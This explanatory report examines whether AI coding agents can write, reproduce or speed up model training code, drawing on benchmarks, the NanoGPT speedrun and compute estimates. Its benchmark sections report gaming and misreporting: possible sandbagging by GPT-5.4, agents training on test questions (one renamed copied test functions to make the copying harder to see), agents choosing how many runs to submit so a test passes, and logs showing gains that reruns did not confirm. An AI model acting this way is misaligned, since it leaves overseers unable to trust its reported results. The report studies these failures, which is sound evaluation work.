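# Can AI systems write capable models from scratch, and does automated code generation help or hinder safety research?

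## What it takes to make an AI model, and what the question asks

Automated AI development is the use of AI systems to write, run and improve the code that produces other AI systems. Engineers have long used software to search for better settings for their models. In the 2020s, language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, became able to write the training programs as well. Cheap, fast programming could speed up AI research, including safety research, which is work on making AI systems do what people intend and detecting when they do not. It could also lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without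 human oversight.

How much code generation can do by itself depends on how much of a model is code.

### The parts of a model and one training step

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its architecture is the arrangement of calculations that leads from input to output. Most language models use the transformer, a stack of similar blocks that combine information from different positions in the text. The calculations contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The loss is a single number that measures how bad the predictions were, and the optimizer is the rule for changing the weights to reduce the loss. Training requires data, which supplies the text to predict, and computation, usually on graphics chips (GPUs). The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data and computation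 into a trained model, and the training pipeline is everything needed to produce a model, from data preparation to the final tests.

Mody (2023), in *GPT in 60 Lines of NumPy*, explains a training step with the sentence "Not all heroes wear capes." A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer makes seven tokens of the sentence, because it splits "capes" in two and counts the full stop. At each position the model then computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary to come next. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody has to label anything. For a text of n tokens the loss is

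L = −(1/(n − 1)) × Σ log p(token i+1 | tokens 1 to i),

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really followed. A model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of log 50,257, or about 10.8. At a loss of 3.28 the right token gets, on a geometric average, a probability of about 1 in 27.

Backpropagation then uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise or fall for each weight if that weight changed slightly. The optimizer moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. In plain gradient descent, the new weight is the old weight minus the gradient times a small constant, the learning rate. The cycle repeats with the next piece of text. In Mody's simplified version, the body of this loop is four lines long.

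### Short programs and large weights

Mody's sixty lines carry out the whole GPT-2 calculation, but they produce readable English only because the program loads weights that OpenAI had already trained. With random weights, they would produce a random string of tokens. The smallest GPT-2 has 124.4 million weights: 38.6 million in the table that turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, 0.8 million in the table for positions in the text, and about 7.1 million in each of the twelve transformer blocks.

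Programs that also do the training are longer, though still small by the standards of commercial software. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, reports that llm.c, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, trains GPT-2 from scratch in about 4,000 lines. Karpathy's later project nanochat covers a complete ChatGPT-style system, including the tokenizer, training, and a web page for chatting, in around 8,000 lines, according to Willison's *nanochat*. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the intelligence of even the largest systems comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki grants that modern AI may look from afar like ordinary software, with a separate technique for each capability, but says these techniques mostly harness the intelligence produced by that much simpler process.

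### What the computation adds up to

As a rule of thumb, a training run takes C = 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, making a prediction takes roughly two of the six operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Backpropagation takes about twice as many, the other four, because it has to compute gradients for both the parameters and the intermediate results that pass between layers.

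Karpathy's llm.c run trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens, so

C = 6 × 124,000,000 × 10,000,000,000 ≈ 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Willison reports that this took 90 minutes on a single server with eight A100 chips and cost about $20. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Karpathy, whom Willison quotes, notes that the model itself changed very little for GPT-3, apart from a doubling of the length of text it could take in. By the same rule, training GPT-3 still took about 42,000 times as many operations.

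Outsiders mostly have to estimate the training compute of current models. Our World in Data, which charts figures from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, puts the highest estimate at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra of September 2026. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure. Anthropic's runs seem to be smaller. The Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) reports that the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ operations. The forum commentator Vladimir Nesov points out, in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

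| Training run | Operations | Multiple of the GPT-2 run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest size (2024 reproduction) | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.2 × 10²³ | 42,000 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 13 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | about 9.4 × 10²⁶ | about 126 million |

At the pace of the $20 run, the eight-chip server would take more than 21,000 years to train GPT-6 Astra, which would cost about $2.5 billion at the same price. These numbers are rough, since the error bands in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* run from a factor of 3 for well-documented models to a factor of 31 for speculative estimates. Even if the GPT-6 Astra figure were 31 times too high, the run would still be about four million times the size of the small one, and even well-written code would not supply the chips, electricity or text for it.

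The final run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* notes that "training compute" excludes the computation used for experiments. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on computation for research and development at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Better code lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) beat GPT-2's performance with about 1,000 lines of code in three hours for $73, roughly a 600th of the original cost. Karpathy credits newer chips, faster software, better algorithms and cleaner data, only some of which a programmer can write.

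### Coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the output and tries again, with little or no human help. A separate program gives the model access to a command line and a set of files, runs the model's commands, and returns the results to it as text.

A model's programming skill comes from two stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict large amounts of text, including source code. Post-training then shapes its skills and behaviour. Kaplan describes the main method of post-training, reinforcement learning, as the stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems, among other things. For programming, the model attempts a task many times, an automatic test scores each attempt, and the optimizer changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely, roughly speaking. The method suits verifiable tasks, whose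 results a machine can check easily, such as writing a program that must pass a set of tests. It suits fuzzy tasks less well, since judging whether a research question was worth asking, for example, takes an expert. It can also lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers.

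The AI company Prime Intellect ran such agents in a loop to work on training code, and published their notes and the logs of about 10,000 runs. Anthropic's Opus repeatedly stopped instead of continuing the loop. OpenAI's Codex never stopped, but it sometimes spent hours on the same few hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that an engineer chooses before training begins.

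### The NanoGPT speedrun

Prime Intellect's task was a variant of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that much of the later evidence draws on. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Entrants look for the fastest way to train a language model on eight H100 chips to a loss of 3.28 or less, measured on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. Karpathy's GPT-2 run reached that loss in 45 minutes on the same hardware, and it serves as the baseline, the existing result that a new method has to beat.

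Entrants may change almost anything, including the architecture, the optimizer and the batch size (how much text goes into one training step). They may not alter the stream of training or test text, or switch on extra compiler options, some of which save seconds of training but add half an hour of preparation. Because two runs of the same program end at slightly different losses, an entrant must submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss meets the target. The organisers waive this proof for entries that only make the same mathematics run faster, and some errors have got through as a result. Records 22 to 25 probably all averaged 3.281, just above the target, and Jordan let them stand because the likely cause was Jordan's own change, made while re-timing an earlier record.

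By late October 2025 the record was 2.345 minutes, and it has fallen since. A second track has a stricter target, a loss of 2.92, which matches a baseline model with 350 million parameters. Prime Intellect's agents worked on a third track, where the model and data are fixed and only the optimizer can change.

The competition is useful for testing AI because each record comes with its date, code and a description of what changed. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) turned this history into 19 tasks in which an agent gets the previous record's program and must reproduce the next improvement. The reasoning models of mid-2025 struggled to do this even with detailed hints. Tricks that work on a tiny model may also not help a large one. Jordan and colleagues scaled their October 2024 program up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the GPT-2 of that size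 on a test of common-sense sentence completion for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's code, but they expect that some of the speedrun's methods won't carry over.

### Three meanings of "from scratch"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing code, setting up infrastructure, overseeing training) and research. When people ask whether an AI system can write a model from scratch, they may mean a task that is nearly all engineering, mostly research, or somewhere in between.

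The engineering task is reproduction, which means rebuilding a learning system or a result that people have already published. Karpathy's llm.c is a human example. The agent may well have been trained on the original, and comparing the copy with the original shows whether the copy works. Coding agents can now reproduce a number of well-known systems.

Improving an existing system requires more of the agent, which starts from a working program and must beat its score. Many speedrun records came from such improvements, including a smaller batch or a faster way of passing gradients between chips. Nobody knows beforehand which change will help, but a few minutes of training are enough to find out.

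Invention means finding a learning algorithm or training method that the system did not already know and that beats a strong existing one. The speedrun's best-known example is Muon, an optimizer devised by people that cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes in October 2024. Muon treats the proposed change to each weight matrix as a combination of independent directions and rescales them to nearly equal size, so that a few strong directions do not dominate the rest. The rescaling function is about a dozen lines long. Invention is hard to test for because of contamination. If the answer was already in the model's training data, an apparent discovery may be recall. AI systems still lag well behind people at invention when testers rule out contamination as far as they can.

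An agent that could do all of this would still need someone to pay for the computation before its program became a capable model.

### Branwen's argument from short code

In 2021, when code-writing models were new, the independent writer Gwern Branwen predicted in a forum comment that they would disappoint most programmers but might matter a great deal for AI research. Branwen's reason was that the code that makes a model learn is short.

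The disappointment would come from maintenance. Professional programmers spend most of their time changing and debugging large existing systems, where code that is 99 per cent right may still be of little use because a person has to check all of it. Branwen cited Amdahl's law, by which the part of a job that does not get faster limits the speed of the whole. If people still have to do a tenth of the work by hand, the job can go at most ten times faster, however fast the machine is. Branwen was therefore confident that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model of that year, would not make programmers even ten times as productive.

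Core learning code, by contrast, is self-contained and runs to a few hundred lines at most, because the complexity of what a model has learned is in its weights. Branwen pointed to one estimate that a formerly leading image-recognition network takes only 1,032 bits to specify, and to famous advances that changed one to three lines of a program, such as a better starting value for the weights, a simpler activation function, and a shortcut connection that let much deeper networks train. The number of possible programs of a few hundred lines is still enormous, and most of the effort in earlier automated searches went to candidates that made no sense. A model that has learned what working code looks like could propose only plausible changes, and test runs could identify the few that help. Such a model can be wrong most of the time because a failed candidate uses up only one experiment, whereas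 a bug in production code can drive away a customer or take a week to fix.

The argument depends on test runs taking little compute and on gains in small tests carrying over to large models. If both are true, a code generator could be nearly useless for fixing ordinary bugs and still speed up the rewriting of a core learning algorithm enormously. Branwen also thought there might be no warning, since a program can be one line short of a breakthrough and perform no better than its predecessors.

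## Rebuilding known learning systems

Branwen expected code generators to do best on short, self-contained learning programs. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, is one such program. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In April 2026, Sherwood, Aybar and Kaplan (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan) published a test of whether coding agents could build an AlphaZero-style system for Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four.

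### How AlphaZero learns

An AlphaZero system combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. The network takes a board position s and computes a probability P(s, a) for each legal move a, as a first guess at which moves are worth considering. It also computes a value v between −1 and 1, an estimate of how the game will end for the player about to move. The network's weights start out random, so both outputs are uninformative at first.

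The search looks ahead by simulating many lines of play, often hundreds for a single move. At every step of a simulation it follows the move with the highest

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

N(s, a) is the number of times earlier simulations tried the move, N(s) is the total for all moves from that position, Q(s, a) is the average value those simulations found, and c is a constant. A move to which the network assigns a high probability starts with a large bonus. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the choice comes to depend more on Q(s, a). When a simulation reaches a new position, the network estimates its value. The program passes that value back up the line of play and reverses its sign at every step, because a position that is good for one player is bad for the other.

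After the last simulation, the program picks its move in proportion to how often the search tried each one. These proportions, written π, are usually a better guide than the network's first guess because they come from looking ahead. When the game ends, the program also has the result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Retraining then changes the weights to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log P(s, a),

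usually with a small penalty for large weights. The squared term teaches the network to predict results, and the sum teaches it to guess the moves that the search would prefer. A better network makes the next search stronger, a stronger search produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

None of this takes much code. But with a mistake such as a missing sign reversal, the system keeps playing and training without crashing, but it does not improve. The agent has to work out from the training results that something is wrong.

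### The Connect Four test

Sherwood and colleagues gave each agent a short prompt, three hours and one consumer graphics card. The three hours had to cover both programming and training, so debugging reduced the time left to train the player. Four agents made eight attempts each, which produced 32 systems.

The opponent was a solver, a program that plays Connect Four perfectly. The player who moves first can always win the game, as two programmers showed independently in 1988. A learned player that moves first can therefore beat the solver, but only if it never makes a move that gives up the win, because the solver makes no mistakes that would let it recover. This is a strict test, but it covers only one line of play, so a player that passes may still make mistakes in positions that never came up.

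The players that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 built won seven of their eight games against the solver when moving first. No other agent's players won more than two. Eight attempts are few, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If two agents were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in 25.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used far less of its three hours than the other agents. Self-play systems generally improve with more games, so an agent that stops early is likely to produce a weaker player. One possible cause is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability, for instance because the model has recognised a test. Sherwood and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again with shorter prompts that read less like an evaluation, and it used much more of its time. Sandbagging could explain this change, but the new wording might also have led the model to work longer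 for reasons unrelated to being tested. The extra time did not make the players clearly stronger, so the follow-up could not show that GPT-5.4 had been hiding an ability.

### From papers to working code

AlphaZero is famous and programmers have explained it many times, but most research exists only as a paper that leaves out details. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* that this makes replication an underspecified problem, because whoever repeats the experiment has to infer the missing details and try them out.

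In mid-2025 agents were poor at rebuilding known learning systems. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark tested whether they could recreate the next speedrun record, with hints ranging from pseudocode to a text resembling a research paper. An agent's score was the share of the human speed-up that it recovered. If people had cut the training time from ten minutes to eight, an agent that reached nine would score 50 per cent. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents recovered only 46 per cent even with hints.

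PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, was harder because agents were given none of the original code. They had to replicate 20 papers from the 2024 ICML machine-learning conference, and the papers' authors helped divide the work into 8,316 separately graded items. The best agent, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21 per cent. On three of the papers, machine-learning PhD students and graduates reached 41 per cent after 48 hours.

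*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and stricter test that checks whether the agent obtained the paper's result. It uses 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference, grouped by what the researchers released. For 34 papers, the code, data and trained weights are all available, so the agent only has to run the code. Another 33 come without weights, so the agent has to train the model. The remaining 33 come without code, so the agent has to write it from the paper's description of the method.

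For each paper, Salunkhe and colleagues chose in advance one number for the agent to reproduce, taken from the experiment needing the least compute that still supports the main claim. They also set a time limit of up to 96 hours on an H100 chip. One task is to reach 79.42 per cent accuracy, within a tolerance, on a standard set of satellite images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded the runs from their logs and output files and treated the agent's own report as unverified. An agent that copied the number from the paper got zero. Three people graded the same runs without seeing the model's marks, and their verdicts agreed fairly well with the model's.

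The strongest agent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 41 per cent of the papers with everything released, 27 per cent of those without weights and 12 per cent of those without code. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did slightly better on the papers without code, at 15 per cent. People often fail too. Salunkhe and colleagues cite a long replication effort that reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64 per cent) without the original code, though it covered different papers and had no such time limit.

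Surprisingly, agents failed on most papers even when they had all the materials. Recent models have practically solved CORE-Bench, an earlier test of rerunning published code, but it includes only papers whose code already worked. In *RECLAIM*, the agents had to install the software, resolve version conflicts and decide which experiment to run. They often got close. On the papers without weights, DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved at least a partial result in 22 of 33 attempts but matched the published number in only nine.

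Agents rarely failed for lack of computing time. Failed attempts used on average 29 per cent of their budget. On the papers with the largest budgets, the agents used 6 per cent of it and reproduced one result in 48 attempts. Their most common mistake, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Salunkhe and colleagues also cite MirrorCode, a test of rebuilding whole programs, in which 97 per cent of runs ended before the agent had used half its token budget. Many kinds of agent therefore stop early, which makes the innocent explanation of GPT-5.4's behaviour more plausible. It does not explain why GPT-5.4 stopped sooner than competing models.

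*RECLAIM* tested four models, three of them open-weight, and gave each model one attempt per paper. None was among the strongest models of autumn 2026. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how the best agents would perform, but the sharp drop when the code is missing probably applies more widely.

Falck and colleagues tested stronger models on a smaller job. They removed one results figure from a paper and gave an agent 60 minutes and a seventh of an H200 chip to recreate the experiment behind it, scaled down if necessary. They also trained their own agent for this work, Faraday, which has 27 billion parameters and leaves much of the programming to a much larger system, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex alone on 73 per cent of tasks like those in its training, and on 60 per cent of tasks from papers on AI for science, which it had not trained on.

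Faraday's average advantage on those science papers was modest, at 6 per cent over Claude and 8 per cent over Codex. Still, a small model improved a large one's results by directing it, so the large model's programming can't have been the only obstacle. Falck and colleagues found that Faraday more often implemented the mechanism behind a claim instead of hard-coding the expected output, and scaled experiments down more faithfully. An automatic judge supplied both Faraday's training signal and these scores, which could have favoured Faraday, but human experts agreed with the judge on runs where it scored Faraday higher.

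### Training a useful model from an existing one

A base model, which has only been pre-trained, can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. The post-training methods that turn it into an assistant are public, and the agent's task is to choose among them, find data and make everything work.

In PostTrainBench, Rank and colleagues give an agent one of four small base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and ask it to raise the model's score on one of seven benchmarks. The benchmarks cover school and competition mathematics, science questions, programming, function calling (writing a correct command for another program), creative writing and health advice. The agent gets one H100 chip for ten hours and internet access, but no starter code or data. It may not train on the test questions, change the test program or submit a different model. A language model checks each run for cheating,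 and any run it flags gets the untrained model's score.

The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark i has a weight proportional to

1 / (official score on i − base score on i),

where the official score is that of the version the model's own developer tuned for general use. A benchmark on which the developer gained little therefore counts for more.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 at programming, starting from a score of zero on 20 sample problems. It found a public collection of exercises, wrote a filter to remove copies of the test problems, and began training on 203,178 examples. After five hours and 42 minutes, the command timed out with training only 38 per cent complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and trained again. It then tracked down a missing configuration file that had stopped the test program, and used the remaining time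 for a last round with 30,000 examples. The final model solved 37.3 per cent of the test problems. The run took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in fees for the agent.

In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5 to 23.2, while the official versions scored 51.1. That gain overstates how much the models learned from the agent's training, because base models often give a correct answer in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues raised the average to 18.1 without any training, by dropping the chat format and showing the models a few worked examples. For the same reason, they expected later agents to reach about 30 fairly easily.

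Agents did beat the official versions in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma 3 to 89 per cent on function calling, against 67 per cent for Google's own version, and an agent brought Hugging Face's SmolLM3 to 91 per cent, against 84. Google and Hugging Face had to produce models that could also chat, reason and write, whereas the agent could train for one test at the expense of everything else. *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026) reduces this advantage by setting the goal of a single model with the highest average over six benchmarks.

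Scores have risen quickly since. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers from Alibaba and several Chinese institutions, lists 36.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's main model of July. The newest figures are in *RSI-Prime* (Zheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the early November leaderboard for a revised version of the test. That version has six benchmarks and omits function calling, and the paper's table covers one base model, Qwen3-4B. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 leads with 53.7, and GPT-6 Astra has 50.8.

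| Agent | Base models | Untrained | After the agent's training | Official version | Share of gap closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | four | 7.5 | 23.2 | 51.1 | 36% | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | four | 7.5 | 36.2 | 51.1 | 66% | *TrainExplorer* |
| GPT-6 Astra | Qwen3-4B | 15.5 | 50.8 | 61.2 | 77% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Fable 5.1 | Qwen3-4B | 15.5 | 53.7 | 61.2 | 83% | Zheng and colleagues |

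The test changed, so the last two rows are only loosely comparable with the others, but the direction is clear. Fable 5.1's models beat the official version of Qwen3-4B at writing, health advice and programming, but were far behind in competition mathematics, scoring 25 per cent against 53. That benchmark has almost a quarter of the weight, and the shortfall there accounts for 6.9 points, nearly all of the remaining gap.

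A model's score depends partly on the harness, the program that connects the model to its tools. Anthropic's Opus 5 scored 39.9 in Claude Code and 50.2 in a harness called Locus. About half of that difference comes from the programming benchmark, where the Claude Code entry has exactly the untrained model's score, which is also the score a disqualified run receives.

### Narrow strategies

Agents could choose any training method, but Rank and colleagues found that in March they all relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. Only the Claude agents also tried reinforcement learning, always as a later stage. The others repeatedly changed the data and settings in their scripts but not the basic approach.

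This was still a problem in July. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers a shorter version of the test, with three base models, four benchmarks and five hours per run. GPT-5.6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra selected data and ran experiments better than GPT-5.5. However, they often fell back on a few strategies and could not yet reliably design a full post-training recipe for different models and goals. OpenAI also found that when models had more time to reason, they sometimes optimised too narrowly for the evaluation, which made the results worse. An agent can check its model against the evaluation as it works, so it can easily overfit by pursuing small gains that disappear in the final test. OpenAI calls this a poor research decision.

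TrainExplorer reduces the strategy problem by giving an agent a library of more than 300 papers to plan from and having it change one component at a time, so that it can tell which change worked. With GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, the score rose from 31.7 in ordinary Claude Code to 39.0, above GPT-5.6 Sol. The agent switched strategy in 37.5 per cent of cases, compared with 9.5 per cent for Claude Code. With the smallest base model, combining the library with one-at-a-time changes produced a higher score than using either alone.

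In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) did something similar, giving agents written procedures for planning, preparing data, training, testing and keeping a log. The procedures encode what experienced engineers do. For instance, agents had to check how the benchmark presents its questions before formatting any data, and do a small trial run before a large one. GPT-5.4's score rose from 23.2 to 26.9, on a different chip from the official one. Removing the testing procedures raised the share of failed test commands from 7.6 to 22.8 per cent. Many of the errors were mundane, such as using the wrong conversation format for the training examples.

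Yu and colleagues also provide a check on *RECLAIM*, whose best agent was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without the procedures and in the same harness, that model scored 12.1 on PostTrainBench, well behind the 19.7 scored by GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since replaced.

Developers can also train the skill directly. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded strong models training other models and discarded the runs with typical mistakes. Some agents had never changed the setting that marks where an answer ends, so the models they trained could not stop writing. Others had tried many training recipes without looking at any wrong answers. Training on the remaining runs raised a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 13.1 to 30.0 on PostTrainBench. Zheng and colleagues raised the larger GLM-5.3 from 36.6 to 48.2 with 350 recorded runs, after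 masking the agent's poor decisions so that GLM-5.3 would not imitate them. If a few hundred examples can help this much, the low scores of early 2026 were partly due to a lack of practice and are weak evidence of how good such agents can become.

### What a ten-hour test leaves out

PostTrainBench begins after pre-training, the most expensive part of making a model. In *No Second Run* (2026), the developers SII and Xinxu AI describe how they pre-trained a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token. Pre-training used 11.8 trillion tokens, and the project took three months. A run of this kind takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, at least 20,000 times the PostTrainBench allowance, and most projects can afford only one at full length.

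An agent in PostTrainBench can download a finished dataset, but SII and Xinxu AI had to make theirs, using six pipelines and more than 30 processing stages to turn raw web pages, documents and code into 1,053 subsets. The training software went through more than 130 versions, and its configuration had 106 fields. An experiment to isolate the cause of one problem takes weeks of GPU time, so teams never test most of their hypotheses in a full run. A good score during pre-training can also be misleading, because some ways of raising it, such as mixing in question-and-answer examples too early, make the model respond less well to later training.

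Some failures at this scale don't show up in the usual metrics. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, and training has to keep the load on them reasonably even. In a pilot run, two layers became badly unbalanced while the average over all layers looked normal. *No Second Run* traces one such anomaly to an infrastructure change that interacted with the optimizer's settings. No single team had all the evidence to find the cause.

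Human teams ran the project throughout, but agents scanned internal measurements that nobody had time to read and helped resolve five problems of this kind in about a month. At one trillion tokens, the average score on 22 benchmarks rose from 47.8 in the first pilot to 52.0 in the second and 56.8 in the main run. The data and the training recipe changed along with the fixes, so the agents' share of the gain is unknown.

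Even this run was small by the standards of the largest developers. It took about 2 × 10²³ operations, assuming six operations per active parameter per token, which is less than GPT-3 and a few thousand times less than the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. No public test requires an agent to manage a run of that size. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI warns that a good result on its own small pre-training test does not demonstrate the ability to design and operate a run at the largest scale.

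### What contamination does to the evidence

Test questions can contaminate these tests by getting into the training data of the model that the agent trains. This happened often in PostTrainBench, where Rank and colleagues counted 23 flagged cases across five agents in one round of testing. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of the science benchmark, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to overfit. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, also had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. In one case it renamed functions in copied test problems, which made the copying harder to see.

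Contamination can also be accidental. The function-calling benchmark has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often failed to notice this. The same agent beat Google on this benchmark, so that result depends on the judge's ability to catch bad runs. A public dataset can contain test problems that are not identified as such, as one collection of programming exercises did. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge some overlap of this sort between their training data and the programming benchmark.

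It is harder to account for what the agent remembers from pre-training. The AlphaZero paper and many implementations are public, including some for Connect Four, so an agent that builds the system from a short prompt may have seen several complete versions. It still had to write a program that ran, find its own bugs and divide three hours sensibly between coding and training. Three of the four agents mostly failed to produce a player that could beat the solver. But the test can't show whether Opus 4.7 understood why self-play works or could have come up with the idea.

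Choosing recent or unpublished work reduces the risk that agents have memorised the code. Salunkhe and colleagues argue that this risk is lower for papers whose researchers released no code, and they can rebuild their test each year from new conferences. Agents did worst on the papers without released code. This would be expected if they relied on having seen the code, but writing a method from a description is also harder than running existing code, and *RECLAIM* cannot separate the two effects.

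Models that already had the description of a recent training method still fell short of its results when Epoch AI tested them, so memory alone is not enough either.

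## Speeding up training code that already exists

An agent that starts from a working training program only has to make it reach the same result faster. Developers train coding agents on verifiable tasks like this, and the agents have improved at them quickly. The possible speedup still depends on how much work has already gone into the program.

### The loop, and what luck does to it

Karpathy's autoresearch, published in March 2026, is a simple version of the method. The agent reads the current program and makes one change to it. It then trains a small language model for about five minutes on a single H100 chip and measures the loss on held-out text. The agent keeps the change if the loss has fallen, otherwise restores the old program, and then repeats the process. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, which together made a somewhat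 larger model train 11 per cent faster.

Karpathy had not found these changes by hand. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) lists some of them: different optimizer constants, an extra multiplier in the attention calculation, and even a new random seed. The seed is the number a program uses to generate its random starting weights, so changing it can only produce a luckier run, not a better training method.

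Luck matters because the improvements are often smaller than the variation between two runs of the same program. The size of that variation can be worked out from a rule in Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, a test of August 2026 in which agents had to reach the speedrun's loss of 3.28. Prime Intellect accepted a new record only if the average loss of eight runs was below 3.27859. It chose this margin so that luck alone would get a program through about once in a thousand attempts. For a normal distribution, that means a margin of 3.09 standard deviations. Averaging eight runs divides the standard deviation by √8, so for a single run it is about

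σ = 0.00141 × √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013.

If the agent ran the program only once, a program whose true average is exactly 3.28 would meet the same threshold about one time in seven. If an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, with one run each, the best of them will look better than the original by about 2.5σ, or 0.003, on average. The loop keeps whatever looks best, so it accumulates lucky results unless the agent repeats its measurements.

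In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published speedrun trials in which the logs of two agents, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, showed steady progress. When METR reran the final programs, neither was any faster than the one the agents had started from.

Agents can also exploit the statistical test, as some models did in Prime Intellect's earlier trials by choosing how many runs to submit. An agent that keeps adding runs and stops as soon as the average looks good will get a useless change accepted far more often than the test's stated error rate. Prime Intellect therefore fixed the number of runs at eight and used seeds the agent could not change.

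### What the speedrun records were made of

In April 2026, METR used Claude Code to help classify the first 77 records in the public history of the NanoGPT speedrun by the kind of change that made training faster. Since May 2024, 36 contributors had set these records, reducing the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

METR graded each record by how deep its idea was. Upgrading a library or adjusting a setting counts as shallow, and an adaptation that takes real expertise counts as moderate. Deep ideas are new or come from an unexpected field, and a breakthrough is new research that others adopt widely. Shallow and moderate changes together made training about 21 times faster. Deep ideas and breakthroughs together contributed a further factor of only about 1.5.

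METR also recorded where each idea came from.

| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or library | switching to the FlashAttention 3 library | 6.7× |
| Adapted from existing work | a pattern of shortcut connections from image models | 3.0× |
| Invented in the speedrun | the Muon optimizer | 1.6× |

Muon alone sped up training by a factor of 1.26, so all the other inventions together contributed about the same factor. These totals understate how useful an invention can be elsewhere. Developers of much larger models, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, have adopted Muon, whereas a better setting for one small program may not help anyone else. Inventions also became more common as ideas that were easy to borrow ran out. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

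Four of the 77 records, all from late 2025 and early 2026, credit an AI agent alongside a person. Hiverge's agent improved how the eight chips share work. Locus, from the company Intology, combined two operations so that the chip no longer wrote intermediate results to memory, and Aster sped up another memory operation. Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the minimum learning rate and began training on shorter texts. It also found that the compiled program had been silently ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months. Cunningham and Shetty put the gains from Hiverge's agent and Locus at about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent.

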